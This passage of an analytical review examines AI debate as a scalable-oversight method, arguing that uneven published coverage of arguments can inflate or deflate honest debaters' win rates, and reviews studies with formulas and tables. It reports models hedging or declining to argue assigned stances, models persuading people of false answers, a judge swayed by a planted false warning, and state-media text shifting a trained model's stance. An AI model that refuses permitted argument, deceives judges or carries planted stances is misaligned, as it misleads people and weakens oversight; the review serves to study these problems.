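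The drop is too small to show that the training did harm. With 50 questions and two roles, 46% is 46 wins out of 100, and 100 tosses of a fair coin would give 46 or fewer heads about a quarter of the time. Against a much stronger model, DeepSeek V3, the results depended on the role. The trained model won 26% of its 50 debates when defending the official answer, up from 22% (two more wins), and 6% when attacking it, down from 12% (three fewer wins).

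The training also supplied answers, whereas a coverage gap is a difference in arguments. For example, a model can answer an exam question if it has memorized that heavy and light stones fall at the same speed when air resistance is ignored. A model that has memorized the argument can also explain that, if heavy stones fell faster, tying a light stone to a heavy one should both slow the heavy one down and speed it up, because the pair weighs more. It may also know that people object by pointing to feathers, and how to reply.

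In Cao and Zhao's debates, memorizing the answer helped the defender little, because it received the answer anyway. Memorization may have hindered the attacker, whose training favoured the answer it had to attack. The result therefore does not show whether memorized arguments help. Researchers could test this by training a model on essays for one side of a motion and checking whether it then wins more often on that side.

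The experiment shows that a model can learn the right answer to a question without getting noticeably better at debating it. Among 11 models that had not received this training, each model's rank by exam accuracy was within three places of its rank by debate wins, but we would expect this if some models are simply better at both.

### Reluctance to argue the assigned side

Even if a model can recall the arguments for a side, it may present them weakly because its developers trained it to avoid or qualify certain positions. In debate results, this could look like a shortage of material.

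In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) measured how well models follow instructions to take a side. They collected 212 political issues and 3,916 kinds of writing request from real chatbot conversations. Using a sample of these requests, they asked eight models to write about each issue with no stance, a positive stance and a negative stance. The most compliant model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote consistently positive texts on 79% of issues when asked to, and consistently negative ones on 93%. Two smaller models wrote consistently positive texts on only about 58%. Some of this resistance is deliberate and welcome, since the issues include racism and domestic violence.

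Hedging was more common than outright failure. On 36% of issues, GPT-4o-mini usually included drawbacks when asked for a positive text, and on 41% it usually included benefits when asked for a negative one. In a debate, a concession like this gives the opponent a point.

Models were also harder to steer away from a strong default. The more often GPT-4o-mini wrote purely positive texts about an issue when given no stance, the less often it wrote purely negative ones on request (a correlation of −0.65 across issues). This looks like reluctance, but it could also happen because a model trained on few arguments against a position may fill out its criticism with points in favour. Röttger and colleagues say they can't determine from their results what causes the models' partisan leanings.

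Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, found a similar imbalance in live conversation. They randomly assigned 616 people in Britain to four groups. Three groups talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for up to 12 minutes. The researchers instructed the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough with one group, to maintain that it had gone too far with another, and only to discuss the topic with the third. The fourth group recorded their own views without talking to the model. Everyone rated their opinion before and after on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far).

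| | "Not far enough" | "Too far" | No assigned stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, compared with no conversation | −0.96 | +0.38 | −0.37 |
| Conversations in which the model introduced new evidence | 98% | 88% | 73% |
| Conversations in which it engaged with the person's reasons | 85% | 52% | 74% |
| The same, among people who disagreed with the assigned stance | 83% | 25% | – |

The model shifted people's views about two and a half times as far when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough as when it argued that feminism had gone too far. In the "too far" conversations, it also hedged 89% of the time and changed the subject 55% of the time. In the other two groups, it hedged in 56% to 66% of conversations and changed the subject in 21% to 27%.

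The last row of the table is the closest thing to evidence about rebuttal. When someone disagreed with the model, it usually addressed that person's reasons if it was defending one stance and usually avoided them if it was defending the other. A debater who avoided those reasons would leave the opponent's main points unanswered.

Frantzi and colleagues suggest that the "too far" stance conflicted with leanings the model had acquired in training. They also acknowledge that coherent, widely accepted arguments for it may be scarcer, which would be an effect of coverage. The model was told to keep to its stance only if the stance was tenable, which makes reluctance more likely than it would be in a debate. The study also covers only one model and one topic, with no opposing debater. It shows that the quality of the case, the replies and the effect on listeners can all vary with the assigned side,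 but it can't show why.

### Debating with and against a model's prior

The 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues are the most relevant to debate, because the researchers recorded each model's prior and then had it argue both sides. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate. Most of the 145 scenarios were moral dilemmas.

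Carro and colleagues rated the debaters with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. They gave each model one rating for arguing for its prior and another for arguing against it. All four models had higher ratings when arguing for their priors.

The models won more debates when they argued for their prior, even though their arguments against it rated better. For each scenario, Carro and colleagues took three arguments that a model had made for its prior and three that it had made against it, and asked GPT-5-chat to compare them in pairs without telling it which were which. GPT-5-chat more often chose the arguments against the prior as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. These arguments also attacked the opponent more.

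Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's beliefs takes more effort and produces more elaborate cases, as lying sometimes does in people. They question how well this applies to AI. Their suggestion would explain the ratings, but not why the more elaborate cases lost. The table compares three possible explanations with the main findings.

| Finding | Better coverage of the prior's side | Reluctance to argue the other side | Judge's prior |
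|---|---|---|---|
| Models win more when arguing for their prior | Fits | Fits | Fits if the judge shares the debaters' priors |
| Arguments against the prior rate higher on clarity, relevance and evidence | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits |
| Models often choose to argue against their prior when told that the judge disagrees with it | Neutral | Conflicts | Neutral |
| The judge picks the same stance in 84.5% of verdicts on a scenario in simultaneous debates | Fits if the debaters learned from similar text | Fits if the debaters share priors | Fits |
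| The judge picks the same stance in 77.7% of verdicts on a scenario in consultancy | Fits | Fits | Fits |

Reluctance is the weakest explanation for these results. The debaters were instructed not to concede, and a reluctant debater should argue more vaguely and less combatively, but these debaters did the reverse. When GPT-4o argued against its apparent leaning, it gave less evidence and engaged less in the conversations about feminism, but gave more evidence and attacked more in this experiment. The topics and measures differ, but the instructions may well explain much of the contrast, since a firm instruction to win seems to remove most of the reluctance that a looser one allows.

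Coverage is a somewhat better explanation, but it doesn't fit the quality ratings well. Arguments that matched the models' priors rated lower on evidence, when they should have rated higher if models had more and better material for them. The ratings are not decisive, since GPT-5-chat may have biases of its own. Carro and colleagues also describe no check that the evidence was real, and a model with little genuine material could still invent impressive examples.

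Of the three explanations, only the judge's prior fits all the findings. The consultancy results are especially informative because each of the four models argued once for each stance, without an opponent. If the judge had always believed the consultant, each stance would have won half the time. If it had chosen at random, the more common verdict would have made up about 64% of the eight sessions on average. The actual share was 77.7%, so the judge often rejected a case that nobody had argued against. This may be because it was told to probe the consultant's reasoning for flaws and then choose the stance it believed was right.

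Even so, Carro and colleagues inferred the prior of the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, from its verdicts instead of asking for its view beforehand. Some scenarios also have an answer almost anyone would give, such as whether a courtroom judge should take a large bribe to free a defendant. On these, a sensible debate judge would keep choosing the same stance even if neither side had an unfair advantage.

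The higher Elo ratings may be another measure of the side advantage. The debaters seem to have shared many of their priors, such as consistently putting obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise. Where all four models hold the same prior, the debater arguing for it always faces one arguing against it, so the difference in ratings reflects the advantage of that side. In that case, the result is weak evidence about whether models argue better for what they believe.

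### How coverage can act through the judge

Coverage may shape the judge's prior as well as the debater's material, in which case it helps the same side twice. Suppose again that the motion is to make buses free, and that far more has been written in favour. The supporting debater can recall a well-developed argument that free fares speed up boarding. The judge has seen the same argument many times, so it can follow a brief version and may fill in missing steps. The opposing debater may have an equally sound but unfamiliar argument, and has to build it from scratch within the word limit.

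The two effects compound. If better material alone would raise a side's win rate from 50% to 60%, and a judge's familiarity with that side's arguments alone would do the same, each would multiply the odds of winning by 1.5. Together they would raise the win rate to about 69%, assuming each still multiplies the odds by 1.5 when combined. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either effect.

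Some evidence suggests that automatic judges favour common arguments. Kim and colleagues tested six evaluators, including models trained to predict which text people prefer, on essays whose main argument other writers had also made and essays whose main argument was unique. All six favoured the shared arguments, in 59% to 75% of debates for essays by people and 62% to 72% for essays by models, depending on the evaluator. All but one of these results were statistically significant.

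This doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference. Many people may make an argument because it is good, and an evaluator that scored argument quality on 15 criteria also preferred the shared arguments. The evaluators also read single essays, with no opponent to challenge a familiar but weak point. An argument that two or three essayists share may not be common in the evaluators' training data.

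A judge's expectations can also change its verdict when the evidence stays the same. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a case in which model judges checked whether a piece of software had moved 200 database records correctly. A judge confirmed that all 200 had moved, yet lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.70 and failed the work after reading a false warning attributed to an expert. An expectation absorbed from thousands of documents may work differently from one planted in a note, but it would be harder for an experimenter to notice and remove.

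Choosing a judge from another developer may not help much, because different models tend to lean the same way. Röttger and colleagues compared how often the models they tested took each stance, scoring the difference between each pair from 0 (identical behaviour) to 1 (no overlap). The average difference did not exceed 0.02 for any pair, although the Chinese model Qwen differed clearly on two issues about Chinese politics. The similarity probably starts in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues found that the same facts tended to have many or few relevant documents across five corpora assembled by different teams, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Ceron and colleagues found the same kind of similarity between corpora for political stances.

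Cao and Zhao came close to testing whether what a judge has memorized affects its verdicts. They used their trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B as a judge, and it ranked four debaters in the same order as the original had. This is weak evidence that memorization makes little difference, because every debater argued both for and against the official answers. A judge that had become biased towards those answers would have helped all four about equally. As with any side swap, the ranking could stay the same even if the side with the official answer won far more often.

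## What uneven coverage does to the honest win rate

Suppose that being right doesn't help a debater, and that the side with better coverage wins 70% of its debates. An experimenter chooses 100 factual motions, and on 80 of them the true side happens to have better coverage. With one debate per motion, honest debaters can expect to win 56 of those 80 and 6 of the other 20. The honest win rate is 62%, which looks like evidence that honesty helps a debater win.

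More generally, let *q* be the share of motions whose true side has better coverage, and let *d* be the advantage that coverage alone gives, in points above 50%. Honest debaters win at a rate of 0.5 + *d* on a share *q* of the motions and 0.5 − *d* on the rest:

honest win rate = *q*(0.5 + *d*) + (1 − *q*)(0.5 − *d*) = 0.5 + (2*q* − 1)*d*

The bias, (2*q* − 1)*d*, is zero when *q* is 0.5, because the debates that honest debaters win because of coverage then balance the ones they lose because of it. The bias is negative when *q* is below 0.5. With *q* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.20, the honest win rate is 38%, which makes it look as though lying helped.

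Adding more motions of the same kind doesn't reduce the bias. With 1,000 motions the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the experimenter would only become more confident in the misleading 62%.

The formula also assumes that every lead in coverage is worth the same number of points. If leads differ in size, a set with *q* = 0.5 can still give a misleading win rate. Suppose that being right gives a debater no advantage in itself, and that the true side has a large lead in coverage on half the motions, worth 25 points, while the false side has a small lead on the other half, worth 5. Honest debaters then win 75% of debates on the first half and 45% on the second, or 60% overall.

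### Adding an advantage for truth

The same two win rates, 75% and 45%, could also arise if truth does help. For example, truth might add 10 points on every motion, while coverage adds 15 points when it favours the honest debater and subtracts 15 when it doesn't. If *t* is truth's contribution, the honest win rate is 0.5 + *t* + (2*q* − 1)*d*.

| Share of motions whose true side has better coverage (*q*) | Calculation | Honest win rate | Bias |
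|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 45% | 69% | +9 points |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 45% | 60% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 45% | 51% | −9 points |

The debaters and the judge are the same in every row. A team that used the set with *q* = 0.8 would report almost twice truth's real advantage, 19 points instead of 10. With *q* = 0.2, the honest win rate would be 51%, which the team couldn't distinguish from chance with 400 debates. If *q* fell below one sixth, honest debaters would lose more often than they won. An experimenter who collects popular misconceptions to make the test difficult might build such a set by accident, although well-known misconceptions are also often debunked.

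The win rates of 75% and 45% are therefore possible whether truth adds 10 points to the honest win rate or adds nothing. Motions with equal coverage would help to separate these explanations, since honest debaters should win 60% of those debates if truth adds 10 points and 50% if it adds nothing. Adding points is a simplification, because a win rate can't go above 100%. If truth and coverage multiply the odds of winning instead, the same two figures imply an honest win rate of about 61% at equal coverage, so the simplification makes little difference here.

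Truth's contribution could also vary between motions, or even be negative. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer in some debates. In 2026, Carro and colleagues found a hint of this when they had panels of three to seven judges discuss their answers. On panels of similar judges, a correct minority gave up its answer more often than an incorrect minority corrected its own, even when the correct minority was more confident. On panels of dissimilar judges, the pattern reversed.

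Carro and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a debater convinced of a wrong answer may argue for it as effectively as its opponent argues for the right one. A model that has read much more in favour of a false answer may well believe that answer, and the honest debater then argues against its own prior.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to isolate how much truth contributes to persuasion. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with a model for up to five minutes. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. In 677 conversations where the person had started with the opposite answer, the model persuaded them 81% of the time when it defended the truth and 71% of the time when it defended a falsehood.

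Jones and colleagues note that the true answer was always the one the model would have given if asked neutrally, so the 10-point difference may arise because models argue better for answers they already favour, rather than because those answers are true. If the models' preferences came from coverage, the result resembles an experiment with *q* close to 1.

Human persuaders often believed the wrong answer, so their results partly separate the effect of a persuader's belief from the effect of the truth. When they argued for the truth, they persuaded 57% of people if they had got the question wrong and 55% if they had got it right, so their own belief made little difference. Belief seemed to matter more when they argued for a falsehood. In each participant's last conversation, they succeeded 43% of the time if they had originally chosen the false answer and 26% if they had chosen the true one.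 These figures come from only 178 conversations, and nobody argued the other side, so they are at best a rough guide to debate.

### Rising win rates across stronger models

Better recall can raise the honest win rate even if reasoning doesn't improve. A model that remembers little of what it has read gains little from a large literature. As its recall improves, *d* grows, and if the true side has better coverage on most motions, the honest win rate rises too. Newer models usually recall more as well as reason better, so an honest win rate that rises as models improve may not show that debate will keep working with still more capable systems.

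The next table uses invented figures to compare an older model with two possible successors on a set with *q* = 0.8. For the older model, truth contributes 4 points and coverage 5. One successor improves only by recalling more, which raises coverage's contribution to 20 points. The other improves only by reasoning better, which raises truth's contribution to 13.

| | Honest win rate where the true side has better coverage | Honest win rate where the false side has better coverage | Overall |
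|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 59% | 49% | 57% |
| Newer model with better recall | 74% | 34% | 66% |
| Newer model with better reasoning | 68% | 58% | 66% |

Both successors improve by 9 points overall. But when the false side has better coverage, better recall makes honest debaters lose more often, while better reasoning makes them win more often.

But an experimenter shouldn't rely on those motions alone. Once a model can recall the main arguments for both sides, further improvement in recall may shrink the advantage of the side with more published argument. The honest win rate would then rise from 34% towards 54% on those motions, with no improvement in reasoning, and fall from 74% towards 54% on the others. Tracking both the midpoint of the two groups and the distance between them is safer. In the table, better recall leaves the midpoint at 54%, while better reasoning raises it to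 63%. Better reasoning could also narrow the distance, if it lets a debater construct good arguments that nobody has published. The judge has to stay the same throughout, because a new judge has a different prior.

Chess is a cleaner example of uneven progress. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested models on three groups of 500 positions. The first group contained opening positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of expert games. The second was generated by playing ten random moves for each side, and the third by placing pieces on random squares. The researchers scored each move by how much it worsened the player's position and gave illegal moves the maximum penalty.

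Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the average loss fell by 70% in the familiar openings, 11% after random moves and 6% with randomly placed pieces. A test made up mostly of familiar openings would therefore have shown much more progress than one made up mostly of random positions. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that the random positions may also be harder for reasons unrelated to familiarity.

Those figures are for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. When it reasoned at moderate length, its average loss fell by a further 77%, 85% and 65% in the same three groups. Extra reasoning therefore helped far more in unfamiliar positions than the change of model did. A debate experiment should test the two changes separately, rather than compare an older model without extended reasoning to a newer one with it.

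The effect of recall probably also depends on the subject. *Too Big to Think* (2025) cites research in which memorization helped with knowledge-heavy tasks and generalization with reasoning-heavy ones, so a rising honest win rate is more suspect on history motions than on logic puzzles. A rise is even less suspect on hidden-text tasks, where Khan and colleagues found that the honest side's advantage grew with the debaters' skill.

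### When truth attracts the arguments

A serious objection to treating coverage as a bias is that true claims tend to attract good arguments. Researchers who study a real effect can replicate it, and critics eventually give up objections that fail. If honest debaters win because this process gave them better material, they still win because they are right, and removing the effect of coverage would understate how much truth helps.

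Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* is a well-known source for the broader idea that logical debate, unlike violence or rhetoric, is stronger in the hands of the side that is right. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* quotes this claim. A literature built up through honest debate would be part of that side's strength.

A judge can also treat a lack of arguments as evidence. If hundreds of laboratories have tested a supplement and its defender can't cite one favourable trial, the judge has good reason to doubt that it works. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg's paper *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) is named after this kind of inference. The inference depends on somebody having looked for the evidence and reported it. An article in the Illinois Times describes a man who refused to believe that extreme poverty had fallen sharply,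 because he thought he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but the news had barely covered it.

Being true can even reduce a claim's coverage. Alexander's essay opens with Tim Harford's argument that important truths are often dull, while engaging falsehoods are easy to invent. In a later essay (available as a recording on Play Podcasts), Alexander asks whether argument might favor the wrong side on some issues. For example, a traditional practice might work well even though its critics have published many plausible objections and nobody has written down why it works.

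This diagram separates truth's effect on coverage from the effects of other causes:

```
Truth -----------------------------> Verdict
   \                                    ^
    \                                  /
     +---------> Coverage ------------+
                    ^
                    |
     Fashion, funding, language, platform
```

The direct arrow from truth to the verdict stands for how being right helps during the debate, such as by making a case easier to defend under questioning. The route through coverage stands for the arguments people had already written for a side because it is right. The arrow from below stands for everything else that makes people write more for one side. For example, an industry can pay for research that suits it, or a debating site can attract users who mostly agree.

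Government control of the media provides some of the best evidence for that last arrow. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a large open training corpus for text that closely matched articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 1.64% of all documents, but in 3% to 24% of those that mentioned political leaders and institutions, depending on the search term. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so filtering out official sites would miss most of them.

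Waight and colleagues then trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, further on state-scripted news. After 6,400 articles, it answered questions about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text also made its answers more favourable, but by less. This is direct evidence that changing the training text can change a model's stance, but not that the model became better at arguing for that stance. The model had also seen little Chinese before, which may have made it easier to influence. Waight and colleagues expect the same mechanism to work for companies, interest groups and religious denominations that can make large amounts of text easily available.

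The size of this effect probably varies by language. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media supplies up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports filtering Russian text on topics such as the war in Ukraine and LGBT rights, because Russian law suppresses opposing views. A motion is equally true in Russian and English, so truth alone can't explain any difference in its coverage gap between the two languages.

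### Direct and total effects

In causal inference terms, coverage is a mediator, a step on one of the routes by which truth affects the verdict. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a guide for physics education researchers, gives an example with a direct effect of 0.35 and an indirect effect of 0.13, for a total of 0.48. Holding the mediator fixed leaves only the 0.35. The objection is therefore correct about total effects, since an estimate of how much truth helps altogether should include the effect that runs through coverage.

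But the unadjusted honest win rate may not measure the total effect either. *EIC (Expert Information Criterion) not AIC* (2020), a guide for biologists, distinguishes mediators from confounders, which are common causes of the two things under study and do need adjustment. The source of the motions can be a confounder. Suppose an experimenter takes all the motions from a website that publishes long rebuttals of health myths. The site's editors have chosen which claims enter the experiment, and so which sides are true, and have also supplied much of the text for those sides.

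In the example with an honest win rate of 69%, truth directly contributes 10 points and coverage contributes 9. Truth's total effect is 19 points if true sides have better coverage entirely because truth attracts arguments, and 10 points if they have it entirely because of how the experimenter chose the motions. If truth alone would give 65% of true sides better coverage, and the choice of motions raised that to 80%, truth's total effect is 14.5 points. No one appears to have estimated how much of coverage's contribution comes from truth for real motions. Doing so would require measuring funding, language and the other outside causes of coverage, because adjusting for coverage itself removes its whole contribution, including the part due to truth.

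### Choosing an estimate for the intended use

A fact-checking service that uses debate on well-known controversies can reasonably rely on published arguments. Its operators want to know how often the judge will be right, and an honest debater's win is still a correct verdict even if it depends on good published arguments. They only need to test on motions with the same mix of coverage as the ones the service will face.

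Scalable oversight, debate's original purpose, is different because it includes questions that nobody has written about. If two models debate whether a newly written program contains a hidden flaw, they may know a lot about similar flaws, and that knowledge may favour one side, but neither can recall a published argument about this program. The honest debater has to win by finding the flaw or by showing that the alleged flaw is harmless. The premise that Irving and colleagues proposed, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, also concerns what happens within the debate, so a win that comes from a larger literature is not evidence for it.

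*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) calls the relevant quantity here a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of changing one variable while holding the others at chosen values. The chosen level of coverage matters because truth may help by a different amount when each side has 3,000 documents than when neither has any, even though coverage is equal in both cases. Debaters with a large literature can recall replies to each other's main points, but without one, the honest debater has to think of replies during the debate.

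The table matches each question to an estimate, using the invented win rates of 75% and 45%.

| Question | Estimate | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How often will the judge be right on motions like these? | Unadjusted honest win rate, with the same mix of coverage as in use | 69% if *q* = 0.8 |
| How often does the honest side win, counting the arguments that truth attracts? | Honest win rate adjusted for outside causes of coverage, but not for coverage itself | 60% to 69%, if truth attracts coverage |
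| Does truth help when neither side has more material? | Honest win rate at equal coverage | 60% |
| Does truth help when there is no literature? | Honest win rate on motions with almost nothing published on either side | Unknown, possibly near 60% |
| How does debate perform if someone has flooded the web with arguments for the false side? | Honest win rate where the false side has better coverage | 45% |

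The honest win rate may be below 60% when no literature exists, because judges are then likely to be unsure too. In conversations analysed by Jones and colleagues, arguing for the truth gave models an estimated 17-point advantage with people who were 90% confident in their initial answer, but only about 1 point with people who were 50% confident. Most of the difference came from people who were confident and right, and so were hard to mislead. An opponent who points out errors might also protect an unsure judge from being misled, but these conversations had no opponent.

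## How far published debate experiments are exposed

No published debate experiment gives enough information to calculate how much uneven coverage affected its results, but readers can usually tell from the design whether the problem could arise. The relevant questions are whether the debaters could have learned arguments for the answers they defended, whether coverage probably favoured the true side, and whether the researchers checked for an imbalance. By these criteria, debates about COVID-19 are highly exposed, while debates about an obscure short story are almost unaffected.

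### Debates about a hidden story

Much of the evidence for debate comes from QuALITY, a public set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Crowdworkers read each text in full and wrote questions with four answers. Other crowdworkers tried the questions, some with unlimited time and some with 45 seconds to look at the text. Khan and colleagues used science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, from the free online library Project Gutenberg. They kept questions that every reader with unlimited time got right but fewer than half of those with 45 seconds did. The dishonest debater defended the wrong answer that readers had rated the best decoy.

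Both debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which is now several generations out of date. The model drafted each speech 16 times, and another copy picked the most persuasive draft. Software marked quotations as verified if they matched the story exactly. The table gives the judges' accuracy, which after a debate is also the honest debater's win rate.

| Judge | No debate | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
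| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%. The 28-point gain for human judges is approximate, because those who judged without a debate answered a separate batch of 24 questions.

GPT-4-Turbo may well have been trained on these stories, since they are free online, but the stories don't supply ready-made arguments for either side of a debate. A sample debate from a later QuALITY experiment is about whether a family is travelling through space as missionaries or to make money. Probably no one had ever published a case for either answer. Both debaters also have the full story, so remembering it helps them little. But with a famous text like Hamlet, a model debating whether the prince is really mad can draw on centuries of criticism, even if the judge has never seen the play.

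GPT-4-Turbo could also have memorized QuALITY's answer key. Khan and colleagues tested the judges for this by giving them only the question and the two answers. GPT-4-Turbo scored 48%, about what guessing would produce. Because it served as both debater and judge, the result suggests that the debaters hadn't memorized the answers either. The score is also some evidence that knowing how science fiction stories usually end doesn't point to the right answer, since the judge should otherwise have done better than chance.

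The evidence inside the story can still be uneven. The researchers kept only questions that every careful reader got right, which are questions where the text clearly supports one answer. That support makes the answer correct, so it isn't a bias, but it does make the honest debater's job easier than on an ambiguous question. The evidence also seems to have decided most debates. Model judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with only arguments. The honest debater's poor choice of quotations contributed to 67% of human judges' wrong answers after a debate.

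In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate the same kind of question. The model first imitated transcripts of earlier debates, then debated copies of itself and learned to prefer speeches that made the judge, a specially trained GPT-4-Turbo, more confident in its side. The honest win rate was about 77% over 433 test questions, compared with 68% accuracy in consultancy. Self-play training raised the honest win rate by 4 points. Accuracy was still 75% when the judge read a case for each answer but neither debater had seen the other's case, so most of the benefit came from seeing evidence for both answers and little came from rebuttal.

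Arnesen and colleagues guarded against one kind of leakage by removing test questions about stories that had appeared in the training transcripts. They also asked the model, before its self-play training, which answer it would rather defend, and it chose the correct one 66% of the time. The judge was right in 82.5% of debates on those questions and 65.7% of debates on the rest. Because the stories are obscure, the model's preference must come mainly from reading the text, so this split more likely reflects how hard the questions are, which is how the researchers used it. A similar split on a public controversy could be a sign of uneven coverage.

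Repeating these experiments today would be riskier because a new model may have read arguments for the same answers. QuALITY has been public for years, and research groups have shared transcripts of debates about its questions, including those that Arnesen and colleagues used for training.

### Exam questions and logic puzzles

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended debate to nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. The values in the last column of the table are estimates based on descriptions of the tasks, and nobody has measured them.

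| Task | What the debaters argue about | Side with better coverage |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | A hidden short story | Neither |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a hidden Wikipedia article | Usually the true side |
| GPQA with explanations | Very hard science questions, with a hidden expert explanation | The true side, by design |
| GPQA | The same questions without the explanation | Little on either side |
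| MMLU and MMMU | School and college questions, with images in MMMU | Usually the true side |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite popular misconceptions | Varies |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems | Neither |
| PrOntoQA | Logic puzzles built from invented facts | Neither |

Hiding a text from the judge doesn't always remove the problem. Kenton and colleagues point out that models probably know much more about the facts in BoolQ than about the stories in QuALITY, so the hidden article matters less. In the GPQA version with explanations, both debaters receive an expert's explanation of the correct answer, and one of them has to argue for the wrong answer. The honest debater can quote the explanation directly, while the opponent has to quote it out of context. The experimenters created this coverage gap, which would exist even if the model had learned nothing about the subject in training.

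Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on both the hidden-text and the closed tasks. Compared with no debate, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, on hidden-text tasks. On closed tasks, it helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Kenton and colleagues ran debates with one speech per side between five debaters of different strengths to measure how much having the correct answer helps. They gave each debater separate Elo ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers, and all five had higher ratings with the correct answer. This advantage seemed to grow slightly with debater strength on hidden-text tasks, but it showed no clear trend on closed tasks, where published coverage could matter more.

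An advantage based mainly on recalling published arguments should grow as debaters get stronger, at least at first, so the lack of a trend is weak evidence against that explanation. But Gemini 1.5 Pro judged these debates, and it could often answer the closed questions without help. A judge that can do this will favour the honest debater even after a poor speech. That alone would give every debater an advantage when arguing for the correct answer and make debater strength matter less. Two of the five debaters also used the same model, with one picking the best of four drafts, so there were few points for detecting a trend.

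The false side may also lose because its debater gives up. Khan and colleagues tried debates on MMLU and similar tests before settling on QuALITY, and found that models defending wrong answers often conceded or admitted the errors in their own solutions. Changing the instructions did not solve this. If the dishonest debater conceded every time, the honest win rate would be 100%, and the experiment would not measure how well debate exposes a determined liar. Kenton and colleagues may have made weak opposition more likely because they usually picked the wrong answer at random, while Khan and colleagues used the most tempting one.

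Khan and colleagues tried debate on ten public tests, with GPT-4 as both debater and judge, and it beat direct answering only on TruthfulQA. A model that answers directly may repeat a misconception common in its training data, whereas a debater assigned the true answer is pushed to draw on articles that debunk it. If so, even a question on which the false answer is common can have good published arguments for the true one. On GPQA, by contrast, the debaters lacked the knowledge to build a persuasive case for either side.

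Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. On PrOntoQA, 11 of the 12 errors came from the judge's own faulty logic, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw. On TruthfulQA, six of the 12 involved ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater interpreted to suit its assigned answer. Neither pattern suggests that the false side won by having more published material. But if published material usually favours the true side, most of its effect will be in debates that the judge got right, which a study of errors leaves out.

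### When leakage matters for a comparison

A reader on an online forum asked whether the models in the 2024 study had been trained on the test questions. A DeepMind researcher replied that the team had probably not checked in any depth. The researcher thought a check would be difficult and not very important, because the team was comparing methods and leakage should affect all of them similarly.

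This defence is reasonable when the methods use the same questions and debaters and differ in a way that has little to do with recall. Suppose a team compares two ways of ordering the speeches, and better coverage of the true side adds 8 points to the honest win rate under both. Both win rates are 8 points too high, but the difference between them is correct.

The defence is weaker for a comparison of debate with consultancy, even on identical questions. In an invented example, judges would be right 70% of the time after debate and 60% after consultancy if both sides had equal coverage. Better coverage of the true answer then makes a debater or consultant who defends it 10 points more convincing, and leaves the defender of the false answer unchanged. Judges' accuracy rises to 80% after debate but only to 65% after consultancy, because the consultant defends the truth in only half the sessions.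 Uneven coverage alone has widened debate's lead from 10 points to 15.

A comparison with no debate is even harder to interpret, because leakage can make debate look worse or better depending on which model has learned what. If the judge has memorized the answer, its accuracy is already high without debate, and debate has little room to improve it. If the debaters know good published arguments that the judge doesn't, the measured benefit of debate includes the benefit of hearing those arguments.

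The defence fails completely for an absolute honest win rate, because there is nothing to subtract. The researcher also argued that leakage could not be having a large effect, since no method came close to 100% accuracy. This rules out a model that has memorized nearly every answer, but an advantage that raises the honest win rate from 60% to 69% is large enough to mislead and still leaves the rate far below 100%. The researcher suspected that the wording of the prompts mattered more, which may be true but would not make the win rate easier to interpret.

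A check for leaked questions would also miss much of the problem. Even if a team wrote a new question about whether vaccines cause autism and confirmed that it appears nowhere online, the models would still have been trained on many arguments about the answer.

### COVID-19 and climate claims

Published argument on health and climate controversies is uneven between the two sides. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge 121 true-or-false claims about COVID-19. The claims came from a dataset whose creators had labelled each one by checking it against scientific journal articles. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds. They could cite reference sources, and the judges could ask questions. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical of them.

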